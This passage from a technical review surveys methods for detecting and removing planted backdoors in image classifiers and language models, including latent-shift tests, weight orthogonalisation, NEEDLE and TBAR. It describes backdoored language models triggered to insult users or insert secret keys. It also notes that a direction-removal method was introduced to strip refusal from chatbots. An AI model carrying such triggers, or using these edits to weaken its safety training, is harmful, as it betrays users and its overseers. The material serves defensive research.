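| No backdoor, one class slightly closer | 7, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 | 9.9 | 1.30 | −2.23 | Flagged |

The two clean networks differ in only one length, 8 in the first and 7 in the second. That is enough to cause a false alarm, because the other lengths are so similar that even a modest difference stands out.

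With only ten classes, z cannot fall below −3, however short one vector is. If two classes have equally short vectors, neither class's z can fall below −2.0, so the test would miss a backdoor with two such targets. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single target class.

The tests covered six attacks on ResNet-18 models, including LIRA, which learns an almost invisible trigger during training. The table gives the lowest z in each network, with the second-lowest in brackets.

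| Network | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1.48 (−1.25) | −1.52 (−1.46) | −2.45 (−2.35) |
| BadNets | −2.35 (−0.44) | −2.77 (−1.40) | −6.39 (−2.48) |
| TrojanNN | −2.50 (−0.55) | −2.66 (−1.43) | −4.98 (−2.17) |
| Blended | −2.60 (−0.47) | −2.99 (−1.25) | −5.36 (−2.61) |
| WaNet | −2.91 (−0.14) | −3.88 (−1.27) | −6.43 (−1.94) |
| Input-Aware | −2.92 (−0.15) | −4.65 (−1.42) | −6.85 (−2.58) |
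| LIRA | −2.62 (−0.34) | −2.86 (−1.52) | −4.18 (−2.07) |

The true target class had the lowest z in all 18 backdoored networks. On CIFAR-10, its z came close to the limit of −3 for the WaNet and Input-Aware attacks. Iwahana and colleagues also tried each CIFAR-10 class as the target, and the target's z generally fell below −2.0.

They set the threshold at −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, where −2.0 would have flagged the clean network. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of −3.5 could never flag anything. They say the threshold should depend on the dataset but give no rule for choosing it without backdoored examples to compare.

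### Fine-tuning against the reconstructed shift

Once they have a target class, Iwahana and colleagues fine-tune the network on their clean images with a two-part loss:

loss = error on h(x) + β × error on [h(x) + s]

The first part preserves ordinary accuracy. The second trains the network to give the true label even when the representation is shifted by s. If s resembles the shift the trigger causes, this is like training on correctly labelled triggered images, but doesn't require any. The weight β was 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 2.0 for traffic signs and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet.

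Iwahana and colleagues also ran a version that skips the search for the target class and instead uses the vector of a randomly chosen class at each training step. The table shows percentages averaged over the six attacks.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 93.7 | 94.2 | 62.2 |
| Clean accuracy, target class's vector | 92.2 | 93.9 | 58.9 |
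| Clean accuracy, random vectors | 90.6 | 93.9 | 53.8 |
| Attack success, no defence | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| Attack success, target class's vector | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Attack success, random vectors | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

These results are strong but not the best on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM, a general fine-tuning method, did slightly better on both measures, with 92.9% clean accuracy and 2.0% attack success. On traffic signs, however, it left an average attack success rate of 34.1%. SAU, which trains the network against adversarial examples, left fewer successful attacks on both datasets but reduced clean accuracy more. Iwahana and colleagues' weakest result was against BadNets on CIFAR-10, where the attack still worked 10.9% of the time. They did not report recovered accuracy, although the second part of the loss is designed to improve it directly.

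Random vectors worked surprisingly well. Iwahana and colleagues suggest this is because the random choice sometimes lands on the true target class. On Tiny ImageNet, that happens only once in 200 steps on average, so there may be another reason. Training against any class's vector could widen the margins between classes, which would make the backdoor's shortcut less effective. If so, much of the defence's success does not depend on reconstructing the trigger.

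Knowing the target class still helped in some cases. The attack success rate with random vectors was 17.3% for Blended on traffic signs and 20.2% for Input-Aware on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 7.1% and 2.4% with the target class's vector. The experiment does not show what happens if a defender trains against only one wrong class, because the random choices always included the target class.

The method also needs enough clean images. With 1% of the traffic-sign training set, or about nine images per class, no attack succeeded after fine-tuning, but average clean accuracy fell to 70.2%. On CIFAR-10, where 1% provides 50 images per class, average clean accuracy was 90.6%.

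Iwahana and colleagues tried deleting the neurons with the largest entries in s instead. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was still 46.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards made some attacks stronger again, raising the success rate of BadNets from 37.7% to 100%. The vector may identify neurons that respond to the trigger, but deleting them was a much less reliable defence than training the network to tolerate the whole shift.

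### Checking a vision transformer's weights

Karayalçin and colleagues propose a check that needs no images. They reason that if a backdoor creates a shortcut, some early layers may write directly along the direction that the classifier uses to recognise the target class. Early layers in an ordinary network should be less likely to do this, because they mostly process simple features that many classes share.

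For each class, they multiply its list of classifier weights by the matrices through which the first few blocks write to the residual stream. Large positive or negative results mean close alignment. They add up the absolute values that exceed a threshold t to give the class a score, then calculate

Z = (highest score − second-highest score) / max(standard deviation of the scores below the highest, t)

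The top class counts as an outlier if Z is above 3. Using t as a minimum in the denominator avoids division by zero when only one class has values above the threshold.

The check worked well for WaNet and BPP, was often borderline for SSBA and failed for TrojanNN. This fits the steering experiments, in which information about the three subtle triggers reached the class token earlier than information about fixed patterns. If a network recognises a patch only in later layers, its early weights may contain no trace of it.

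The result also depends on the threshold and the number of layers. Karayalçin and colleagues tried a grid of combinations for each network. The correct class scored high across many of them for WaNet, but across a smaller share for SSBA. A defender would have to choose a combination without knowing the attack. The check takes about a minute per model, so trying several combinations is quick, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. Karayalçin and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who controls training could evade the check fairly easily.

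### Recovering triggers from language models

Language models do not have a short list of classes to test, so Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, prompt a model to reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorised, then search that text for strings that affect its attention and output as a trigger would. The method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, but the model must reproduce the poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this requirement on a backdoor related to Harry Potter, where only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

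Qin, Hua and colleagues learn steering vectors that produce a known bad behaviour, then interpret those vectors to work out the trigger's meaning. The method recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Short paths in clean networks

The path into a class can also be short without a backdoor. Some classes may lie closer to the others in latent space, or contain images so varied that their region is easy to reach.

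In Iwahana and colleagues' clean traffic-sign network, classes 2 and 39 had the shortest vectors. In five of the six backdoored traffic-sign networks, one of those two had the shortest vector after the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, class 160 had the shortest vector in the clean network and the second-shortest in four of the six backdoored ones. The same classes have short vectors in separately trained networks, so their closeness probably comes from the data.

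A useful detector must therefore distinguish a planted shortcut from a naturally short path. Its false-alarm rate on clean models measures how well it does so, but most of these studies tested few clean models or none. The table's last column gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, calculated by treating each study's clean models as a single group.

| Method | Clean models tested | False alarms | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
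|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE (Wang and colleagues) | 80 | 2 | 8% |
| Shortest latent shift (Iwahana and colleagues) | 3 | 0 | 63% |
| Transformer weights (Karayalçin and colleagues) | None reported | Not known | Not known |
| Language-model scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 13 | 0 | 21% |

The language-model figures come from the AI News article *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. The FeatureRE count covers its comparisons with six other detectors and includes 20 clean CIFAR-10 models only once. Wang and colleagues list these models separately for each of four attacks, but they seem to have reused the same 20, because each detector's number of false alarms is the same for all four attacks.

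The shortest-shift test can flag a clean network by chance. If a clean network's ten vector lengths were independent draws from a bell curve, the lowest z would fall below −2.0 about 18% of the time. With 43 traffic-sign classes, on average about one class per clean network would fall below that threshold. The lowest z in the real clean traffic-sign network was only −1.52, so its lengths probably do not follow a bell curve, and the true false-alarm rate could be much lower. Measuring that rate would require many clean networks trained on the same data.

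When few models have backdoors, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flagged models are clean, as with screening inputs. In the same comparisons, FeatureRE caught 91% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean ones. At those rates, if 1% of the models in a public collection had backdoors, only about 27% of the models it flagged would be backdoored.

The harm from wrongly flagging clean networks depends on what the defender does next. Discarding every flagged network would waste many good ones. Fine-tuning is less harmful. Iwahana and colleagues found that it lowered average clean accuracy by 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points in backdoored networks. They did not test it on wrongly flagged clean networks, where the drop might be similar.

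## Removing the direction by changing the weights

A defender who has estimated a trigger direction can calculate a change to the weights so that the network no longer produces any activity along that direction. Fine-tuning, by comparison, adjusts the weights by trial and error. The calculated edit is permanent, so the defender doesn't have to intervene on every input, as steering requires.

### Weight orthogonalisation

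*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* introduced this method to stop chatbots from refusing requests. A transformer block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Each adds an update Wz to the residual stream, where z is a list of numbers the layer computes and W is its output matrix.

Let r be a trigger direction of length one, and rᵀ the same vector written as a row. The dot product of r with the update is then rᵀWz, and the part of the update along r is r(rᵀWz). Subtracting that part gives

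Wz − r(rᵀWz) = (W − rrᵀW)z

The layer would compute exactly this if its output matrix were

W_new = W − rrᵀW

so a defender can replace the matrix once instead of correcting every update. Multiplying by rᵀ confirms that the new matrix cannot write along r:

rᵀW_new = rᵀW − (rᵀr)rᵀW = 0

The last step requires rᵀr = 1. If r had length 5, the formula would subtract 25 times too much.

For example, take r = (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Then rᵀW = (2, 3), and rrᵀW has rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4). The edited matrix, W − rrᵀW, has rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6).

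| Input z | Original update | Part along r | Edited update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1.8, 2.4) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (0, 0) |

The original response to (1, 1) lies entirely along r, so the edit removes all of it. This example has only two dimensions, so every edited update lies along the one remaining direction, (0.8, −0.6). A real residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so losing one is much less drastic.

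The residual stream is a running total, so it has no component along r if none of the contributions to it do. The defender therefore has to edit everything that adds to the stream: the matrices that convert the input and its positions into vectors, the output matrices of all attention layers and MLPs, and any constants those layers add. If a single unedited matrix adds (3, 4), the stream again contains 5 units along r, and every later block can read them. Editing all the matrices and constants has the same effect as deleting the direction from the stream after every step.

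This equivalence requires that the blocks change the stream only by adding to it. In a standard ResNet, a ReLU after each addition sets negative numbers to zero. It would turn (0.8, −0.6) into (0.8, 0), which again has a component of 0.48 along r.

The edit is also a projection through the origin, so it removes any activity ordinary inputs have along r, as well as the trigger's contribution.

### Results in vision transformers

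Karayalçin and colleagues applied the edit to the 33 backdoored vision transformers from their steering experiments. For each model, they used matched pairs to compute the trigger direction at one layer, then removed that direction from the embedding layer and from the output matrices of every attention layer and MLP. The table shows averages in percent.

| Dataset | Models | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Recovered accuracy, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
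|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 51.4 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 56.4 | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 | 6.7 | 64.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 |

This is some of the best evidence that later layers use the direction to choose a label. The edit restored far more labels than steering the class token did, probably because it stops every block from writing along r for any token, so later blocks can't copy that part of the trigger's effect back into the class token.

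Recovered accuracy was 17 percentage points below clean accuracy. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to the trigger distorting the image. On CIFAR-100, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the gap varied between attacks.

| Attack | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Recovered accuracy, after | Clean accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7 | 0.0 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
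| WaNet | 75.8 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 70.9 |
| BPP | 98.2 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 71.7 |
| SSBA | 98.0 | 0.1 | 73.6 | 82.8 |
| TrojanNN | 99.7 | 0.0 | 55.7 | 81.6 |
| Blended | 99.5 | 53.9 | 22.8 | 81.9 |

For BadNets and WaNet, the repair was almost complete. The 33-model average excludes both models because their attacks started below 90%. For SSBA, whose trigger is nearly invisible, the gap was still 9 points. Distortion might explain that gap, but the study doesn't test this directly by measuring how well a network without a backdoor classifies the same triggered images.

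Blended on CIFAR-100 was the only attack to resist the edit, and it accounts for most of the 15.9% average in the first table. This may be because the parts of the Hello Kitty cartoon produce different features in different patches, while the edit removes the same direction from every patch. But the edit worked against Blended on CIFAR-10, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The small loss of clean accuracy suggests that the model as a whole still works well, but it does not rule out a large loss on one class. On CIFAR-100, a model that never recognised the target class again would lose at most one percentage point of overall accuracy.

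As with steering, a defender would need the trigger itself, or a good reconstruction of it, and some images to apply it to.

### When the direction overlaps with refusal

In language models, removing a backdoor direction can damage safety training. Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two small models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger was the word "BadMagic" or a particular year at the start of the prompt, and the triggered model would insult the user, refuse a harmless request or insert a secret key into code.

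In one experiment, removing only the backdoor direction from the Gemma model that insulted users after "BadMagic" cut attack success from 100% to 5.5%. But it also made the model less safe. The model had given harmful responses to 47.5% of the harmful prompts in a standard test, and the edit raised that rate by 14 percentage points. The same edit to the matching Qwen model raised its rate by 12.8 points.

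The likely cause is that the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions that control refusal. For the insult backdoors, the cosine between the backdoor direction and the main refusal direction averaged 0.11 on Gemma and 0.29 on Qwen. When Kim and colleagues added three more refusal directions, the overlap with all four rose to 0.40 on Gemma and 0.59 on Qwen. Adding directions can never reduce the overlap, but a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions would overlap with four others by only a few hundredths.

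The extra directions do affect refusal. Kim and colleagues gave the Gemma model 128 harmful prompts, of which it normally refused 95.3%. Deleting the main refusal direction at one layer lowered the refusal rate to 48.4%, and deleting only the other three directions lowered it to 26.6%. Random deletions of the same size as the three-direction deletion left the rate between 64% and 74%.

### How NEEDLE protects refusal

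Kim and colleagues designed NEEDLE to remove the backdoor direction while leaving these four refusal directions alone. It has four steps:

1. **Find the backdoor direction.** Run 100 prompts with and without the trigger, average the activity over each set of responses and subtract. Remove any component along the ordinary mean, then scale the result to length one. This gives a separate direction b for each layer.
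2. **Find the refusal subspace.** Pair 100 refused harmful prompts with 100 similar ones that the model answered. The average difference in activity gives the main refusal direction. The three directions along which individual pairs vary most around that average complete the set.
3. **Edit the output matrices.** Remove b from what each attention layer and MLP can write, without changing what it writes along the refusal directions.
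4. **Correct the drift.** After editing a layer, adjust its MLP to restore the original activity along the refusal directions, then move on to the next layer.

For step 3, let R be a matrix whose columns are the four refusal directions. The part of b outside the refusal subspace is

u = b − RRᵀb

and the edited matrix is

W_new = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

This satisfies both requirements. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², multiplying by bᵀ gives bᵀW − bᵀW = 0, so the layer can't write along b. Since Rᵀu = 0, multiplying by Rᵀ gives RᵀW, as before.

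In the two-by-two example, let b be (0.6, 0.8) and suppose there is a single refusal direction, (1, 0). Then u = (0, 0.8), and the edited matrix has rows (2, 1) and (−1.5, −0.75). The top row, which determines what the layer writes along the refusal direction, is unchanged. To compensate, the edit changes the bottom row more than ordinary orthogonalisation would.

The protected edit is 1/‖u‖ times as large as ordinary orthogonalisation. This factor grows with the overlap. It is 1.25 in the example and would be almost 2 with an overlap of 0.86. If b lay entirely within the refusal subspace, u would be zero and no edit could meet both requirements.

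Step 4 is necessary because editing one layer changes the input to the next, which can change that layer's refusal output even if its own weights still write the same way. NEEDLE runs the partly edited model on stored prompts and responses and measures how far its activity along each refusal direction has moved from the original. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the required correction from the MLP's internal activity, and adds the result to the MLP's output matrix in a form that can't write along b.

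To preserve general performance, NEEDLE edits only layers 12 to 34, so the embeddings and the first 11 layers can still write along the backdoor directions. In the Gemma test, editing all the layers lowered attack success from 3% to zero, and harmful responses rose less. But the model lost about 4% of its score on general benchmarks, compared with 0.2% for the default range.

The same test shows which parts of NEEDLE matter most:

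| Edit to the Gemma model | Attack success (%) | Rise in harmful responses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the backdoor direction only | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| Also protect the main refusal direction | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Protect all four, without correction | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Full NEEDLE | 3.0 | 5.8 |

Protecting four directions instead of none halved the damage. The evidence for the correction is much weaker, because the difference between 6.7 and 5.8 points is only about seven of the 749 responses to harmful prompts.

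### How well NEEDLE works

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four fine-tuning methods. SFT trains the model on 100 ordinary prompts and responses. OSFT uses the same examples but inserts the trigger into each prompt, so the model learns to ignore the trigger. CROW trains consecutive layers to behave more consistently. BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model to find components that backdoors tend to use, then suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model.

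The table gives averages over the six backdoors in each model. Capability loss is the relative fall in benchmark scores, so a negative figure is an improvement.

| Defence | Gemma, attack success (%) | Gemma, capability loss (%) | Gemma, change in harmful responses (points) | Qwen, attack success (%) | Qwen, capability loss (%) | Qwen, change in harmful responses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
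| None | 99.50 | – | – | 99.08 | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67 | 0.48 | +3.95 | 5.00 | 0.72 | −3.74 |
| SFT | 69.25 | −0.77 | +1.44 | 65.42 | −2.00 | −2.43 |
| OSFT | 29.42 | −0.70 | +5.96 | 29.58 | −1.90 | +3.44 |
| CROW | 5.00 | 14.80 | +19.78 | 63.25 | 4.49 | +3.55 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58 | −1.64 | +6.49 | 27.75 | −3.89 | +1.35 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success on both models. It also changed next-word probabilities on ordinary prompts far less than the other methods. Its apparent safety gain on Qwen comes from a single backdoored model, in which harmful responses fell by 28.5 points. In the other five, they rose by 1.2 points on average.

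OSFT is the fairest comparison because, like NEEDLE, it requires the trigger, but its average is misleading. It failed almost completely on the four code backdoors, leaving attack success between 84% and 91.5%, while NEEDLE reduced it to zero on all four. But these backdoors activate only on coding requests, and OSFT trained the models on general instructions, which they already answered normally, while NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts. On the eight models with other backdoors, OSFT did better than NEEDLE, with an average attack success of 0.4% compared with 5.0%.

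NEEDLE's advantage on those eight models is safety. When the backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, OSFT raised harmful responses by an average of 16.8 points, while NEEDLE raised them by 4.4. Training a model to answer prompts it would have refused seems to have weakened refusal more generally.

These refusal backdoors were also the hardest for NEEDLE to remove. It left attack success at 0% and 6.5% on Gemma, and at 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen. A model with such a backdoor answers ordinary prompts and refuses triggered ones, so the difference between the two sets of responses is mostly refusal, which NEEDLE is supposed to preserve.

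Kim and colleagues therefore estimated this direction by generating a response to the ordinary prompt, then measuring the activity over the same words after both the ordinary and the triggered prompt. This removes the difference in text, but the remaining signal on Gemma was at least a hundred times weaker than for the insult backdoors. The overlap with the refusal subspace was still high, averaging 0.62 on Gemma and 0.86 on Qwen.

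Even for other backdoors, the direction seems to represent the attacker's output at least as much as the trigger. When Kim and colleagues translated the directions into words, the insult backdoors gave "stupid" and the code backdoors gave "KEY", along with fragments of the trigger such as "Bad" and "MAGIC". The effect of removing a direction also depended on where the activity was measured. Removing a direction estimated from the last word of the prompt, before any response, left Gemma's insult backdoor fully working, while removing one averaged over the whole response reduced the backdoor's success rate to 5.5%.

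NEEDLE also reduced the success rate of an insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5% in a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, without increasing harmful responses. Kim and colleagues did not test whether later training could restore a removed backdoor, or whether an attacker could design one to resist the edit.

To use NEEDLE, a defender must know the trigger and how to insert it, and have full access to the weights. The results for the code backdoors suggest that the defender must also know which kinds of request activate the backdoor. The method requires harmful prompts, some that the model refuses and some that it answers, but not the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model.

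### Fine-tuning against the class directions

Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD) doesn't require the trigger. It uses the class directions described earlier, which run from each class centroid to the target-class centroid. Amula and colleagues fine-tune the network on clean images and penalize activations that lie in the target's direction. They apply the penalty in the last convolutional layer, where these directions aligned best with the shift the trigger actually causes.

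Let h be the representation of a clean image of class c, P(c) the centroid of that class, and V(c) the direction from P(c) to the target-class centroid. The method starts from the squared distance between the image and its centroid:

D = ‖h − P(c)‖²

The gradient of D, the direction in which it increases fastest, is 2[h − P(c)], an arrow from the centroid towards the image. The penalty is the cosine between this arrow and V(c), and the full loss is

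loss = classification error + λ × cosine of [h − P(c)] and V(c)

with λ normally set to 10. The penalty is highest when an image lies on the target's side of its own centroid, and lowest when it lies on the opposite side. In the earlier two-dimensional example, class A has its centroid at (2, 0) and the target class at (6, 6), so V is (4, 6). An image of class A at (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.98, and one at (1, −1) has a cosine of −0.98. Distance doesn't matter, so an image at (2.1, 0.1) receives the same penalty as the one at (3, 1).

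When a class's centroid has just been computed, the class's images can't all lie on the far side of it, so the penalty pushes the whole class away from the target. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same paper, explains that the centroids then follow. Every five passes through the data, each centroid is updated to a mix of 25% of its old position and 75% of its new one.

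Amula and colleagues tested PGBD on ordinary attacks and on three "semantic" triggers, which are natural-looking objects in the scene. They trained networks to recognise celebrities, with sunglasses, a face tattoo or a mask as the trigger. The sunglasses were real, while the tattoos and masks came from Snapchat filters. The table gives percentages. Those for the ordinary attacks are averages over up to four datasets.

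| Trigger | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.7 | 4.8 | 78.3 | 75.2 |
| Trojan patch | 99.6 | 7.0 | 79.5 | 71.0 |
| Blended | 96.1 | 4.9 | 79.4 | 68.9 |
| WaNet | 90.4 | 0.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| Sunglasses | 86.2 | 5.0 | 93.3 | 71.7 |
| Tattoo | 72.1 | 2.4 | 78.4 | 86.5 |
| Mask | 99.7 | 3.3 | 69.2 | 63.5 |

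PGBD was more consistent than the five fine-tuning methods it was compared with. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM did better against WaNet, but the Trojan patch still worked 88.1% of the time after FT-SAM, compared with 6.8% after PGBD. Sunglasses triggers also still worked 26.0% of the time after FT-SAM, and mask triggers 48.2%.

Fine-tuning with the penalty often reduced clean accuracy substantially. Accuracy fell by 22 points for the sunglasses network and by 9 to 16 points on Tiny ImageNet, where the attacks still worked 14% to 21% of the time. The tattoo network became more accurate, but ordinary fine-tuning without the penalty raised its accuracy further, to 92.3%. Each face dataset had only ten people and about 40 to 50 photographs of each, so the face results rest on few test images. Amula and colleagues did not report how often the repaired networks identified the right person in triggered photographs.

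It is also unclear how much of PGBD's success depends on the trigger direction. A version that treats each class in turn as the target worked almost as well as the main version, much like the random vectors that Iwahana and colleagues tried. Amula and colleagues explain that cycling through the classes keeps all the centroids well separated. If this separation is what weakens the backdoor, PGBD's success shows that pushing classes apart helps, and is only indirect evidence for a shared trigger displacement.

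Another version was meant to approximate the real shift more closely by reconstructing the trigger, adding it to clean images and using the resulting movement of each class centroid. It generally did no better, and with masks, the attack still worked 56.7% of the time. A poor reconstruction of a varied trigger can evidently be less useful than a direction that contains no information about the trigger.

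The main version of PGBD needs the target class and about 5% of the training data, which must be known to be clean. Amula and colleagues infer the class with Neural Cleanse, which may identify the wrong one when the trigger varies between images. The version that cycles through every class avoids this risk but takes longer on datasets with many classes.

### Trigger vectors in weight space

All these methods start from a direction in a network's activity. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, look for a direction in the weights instead. They studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and called their method TBAR. It deliberately strengthens the backdoor, then reverses the change:

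1. Fine-tune the backdoored model on a small set of triggered images with the attacker's target label.
2. Subtract the old weights from the new ones. The result, τ, has one number for every weight in the fine-tuned part of the model.
3. Subtract a multiple of τ from the backdoored model's weights:

repaired weights = backdoored weights − ατ

The best value of α is chosen using a validation set. If fine-tuning took only a single small step, TBAR would be the same as gradient ascent, which trains a model to get the triggered examples wrong. With more steps, the two methods differ. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that prolonged gradient ascent could sharply reduce clean accuracy, while TBAR remained stable.

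TBAR assumes that the weight changes responsible for the backdoor are separate from those responsible for ordinary performance. Unlike weight orthogonalisation, it does not assume that the trigger moves every representation in the same direction. Changing the weights along τ can affect many directions of activity, and affect them differently for different inputs.

In image classifiers built from CLIP, TBAR reduced the average success rate of each BadNets, Blended and WaNet attack to below 2%, and in most cases retained about 96% or more of clean accuracy. In a larger CLIP model with a backdoor called BadCLIP, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples left the attack with a success rate of at least 73.6%. TBAR lowered it to 0.14% with 1,500 triggered examples, while clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.7%.

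A vector from one model could also repair another. Abdelraheem and colleagues computed τ from a model trained on ImageNet and subtracted it from one trained on pictures of scenes. The two backdoors had the same BadNets-style trigger but different target labels. Attack success fell from 91.2% to 1.0%, so the vector can't have depended entirely on the original target class. The transfer did more harm to clean accuracy with the Blended attack, lowering it from 74.8% to 62.9%.

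TBAR normally requires the trigger and the target label. A defender who has only clean images can try to reconstruct the trigger with an existing tool called DECREE. On the smaller CLIP model, using the reconstructed trigger reduced attack success to below 1% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. On the larger one, BadNets still succeeded 15.3% of the time. This approach doesn't work against BadCLIP, because DECREE doesn't detect that backdoor.

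A newer method works without reconstructing the trigger. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. These models use adapters, small trainable parts that connect the image encoder to the language model. The researchers compared the weight changes from poisoned and clean fine-tuning, taking the five main directions of each. Most of the poisoned directions lay within 30 degrees of a clean one, but one was more than 70 degrees from every clean direction. This happened for all six attacks they tried.

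Their method, OrthoPurify, finds such directions by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original adapter on clean examples for as few as two steps. It then applies

repaired weights = backdoored weights − ΔW DDᵀ

where ΔW is the change the suspect fine-tuning made to the original weights, and the columns of D are the directions that don't match. Here the projection is on the right of the matrix, whereas weight orthogonalisation puts it on the left. OrthoPurify therefore cancels the adapter's learned response to certain inputs, instead of preventing it from writing certain outputs. It also leaves the original weights' response to those inputs in place.

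Removing the unmatched directions reduced attack success to almost zero. Keeping only those directions of the weight change restored little of the attack, so the backdoor also depended on what the adapter had learned for its ordinary task. To use OrthoPurify, a defender needs the original public weights and a few clean examples, but not the trigger or the attacker's output. This makes it more practical than NEEDLE for an adapter of known origin, but it can't help someone who has only the finished model.

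## When the trigger direction is also the target-class direction

In Kim and colleagues' language models, removing a backdoor direction damaged refusal because the two overlapped. In an image classifier, the backdoor direction is most likely to overlap with the target-class direction, because the trigger has to make the final layer classify, for example, a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Yu tested whether a defender can delete such a direction, and his results are the strongest evidence against removing backdoors by projection.

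### Projection with matched pairs

Yu used the same 12 ResNet-18 networks as in his measurements of diffuseness, three for each of BadNets, WaNet, Blended and SIG, with 5,000 matched pairs for each network. He computed the singular vectors of the displacements in the last hidden layer, u₁, u₂ and so on, and deleted the first k of them from every image's representation:

edited h = h − α × [(h · u₁)u₁ + … + (h · u_k)u_k]

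Here α is the fraction of each component that the edit removes. Yu tried all 54 combinations of nine values of k, from 1 to 256, and six values of α, from 0.1 to 1, and chose the one with the lowest sum of attack success rate and loss in clean accuracy. A real defender would have neither the matched pairs nor a way to measure attack success, so his result should be close to the best this kind of projection can do.

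| Attack | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.3 | 13.9 | 1.9 |
| WaNet | 99.9 | 68.3 | 2.3 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 88.8 | 2.0 |
| SIG | 100.0 | 94.1 | 0.8 |

Of the four attacks, only BadNets became much weaker. Deleting one direction completely was the best setting for all four, so differences in tuning can't explain why the other three didn't weaken as much.

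Almost all of the loss in clean accuracy came from the target class, where average accuracy dropped from 96.9% to 76.5%. With ten classes of equal size, that drop alone would lower overall accuracy by 2.0 points, slightly more than the average loss in the table.

### A direction the classifier already uses

Yu first checked whether the projection had deleted the wrong direction. The final layer computes the target class's logit using the weight vector w(t), so he measured the cosine between w(t) and the deleted direction, u₁. It was between 0.93 and 0.97 for all four attacks. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The deleted direction was therefore very close to w(t), the direction that matters most for the target class.

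This is what we would expect so late in the network. Suppose the target class is aeroplanes, and every image is near the centroid of the class the network is about to predict. A frog image with the trigger is then near the aeroplane centroid, so its displacement runs from the frog centroid to the aeroplane centroid. Averaged over all the source classes, the displacement points from the other classes towards aeroplanes. The aeroplane weights have to detect the same difference to recognise real aeroplanes.

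Deleting more directions would not have avoided the problem. Yu found an average angle of only 3 to 8 degrees between the trigger's main directions and those the classifier uses for its ordinary task. Each further deletion would probably have removed more of what distinguishes one class from another, which may be why the best setting always deleted just one direction.

### When a deletion changes the label

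An edit changes a triggered image's label from the target class only if it eliminates the margin, which is the target logit minus the highest other logit. Suppose the target logit is 9 and the highest other logit is 4, so the margin is 5. If projection lowers the target logit by 3 and raises the highest other logit by 1, the logits become 6 and 5, and the network still predicts the target class. If the highest other logit rises by 2.5 instead, the logits become 6 and 6.5, and the label changes.

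In general,

new margin = old margin − (fall in target logit + rise in best other logit)

so the label flips when the fall and the rise together exceed the old margin. The best other class doesn't have to be the same one before and after the edit.

When the edit deletes a single direction u completely, the fall is

fall in target logit = (h · u) × [u · w(t)]

Close alignment between u and w(t) makes the second factor large, so the deletion lowers the target logit efficiently. But the predicted label also depends on how far ahead the target class was and how the deletion changes the other logits. In the next table, alignment was almost the same for three attacks with very different results. The new margin is in logits, averaged over triggered images.

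| Attack | Cosine of u₁ with target-class weights | New margin | Labels flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.960 | −0.667 | 85.8 |
| WaNet | 0.967 | 0.108 | 32.5 |
| Blended | 0.961 | 0.444 | 11.8 |
| SIG | 0.928 | 0.754 | 6.0 |

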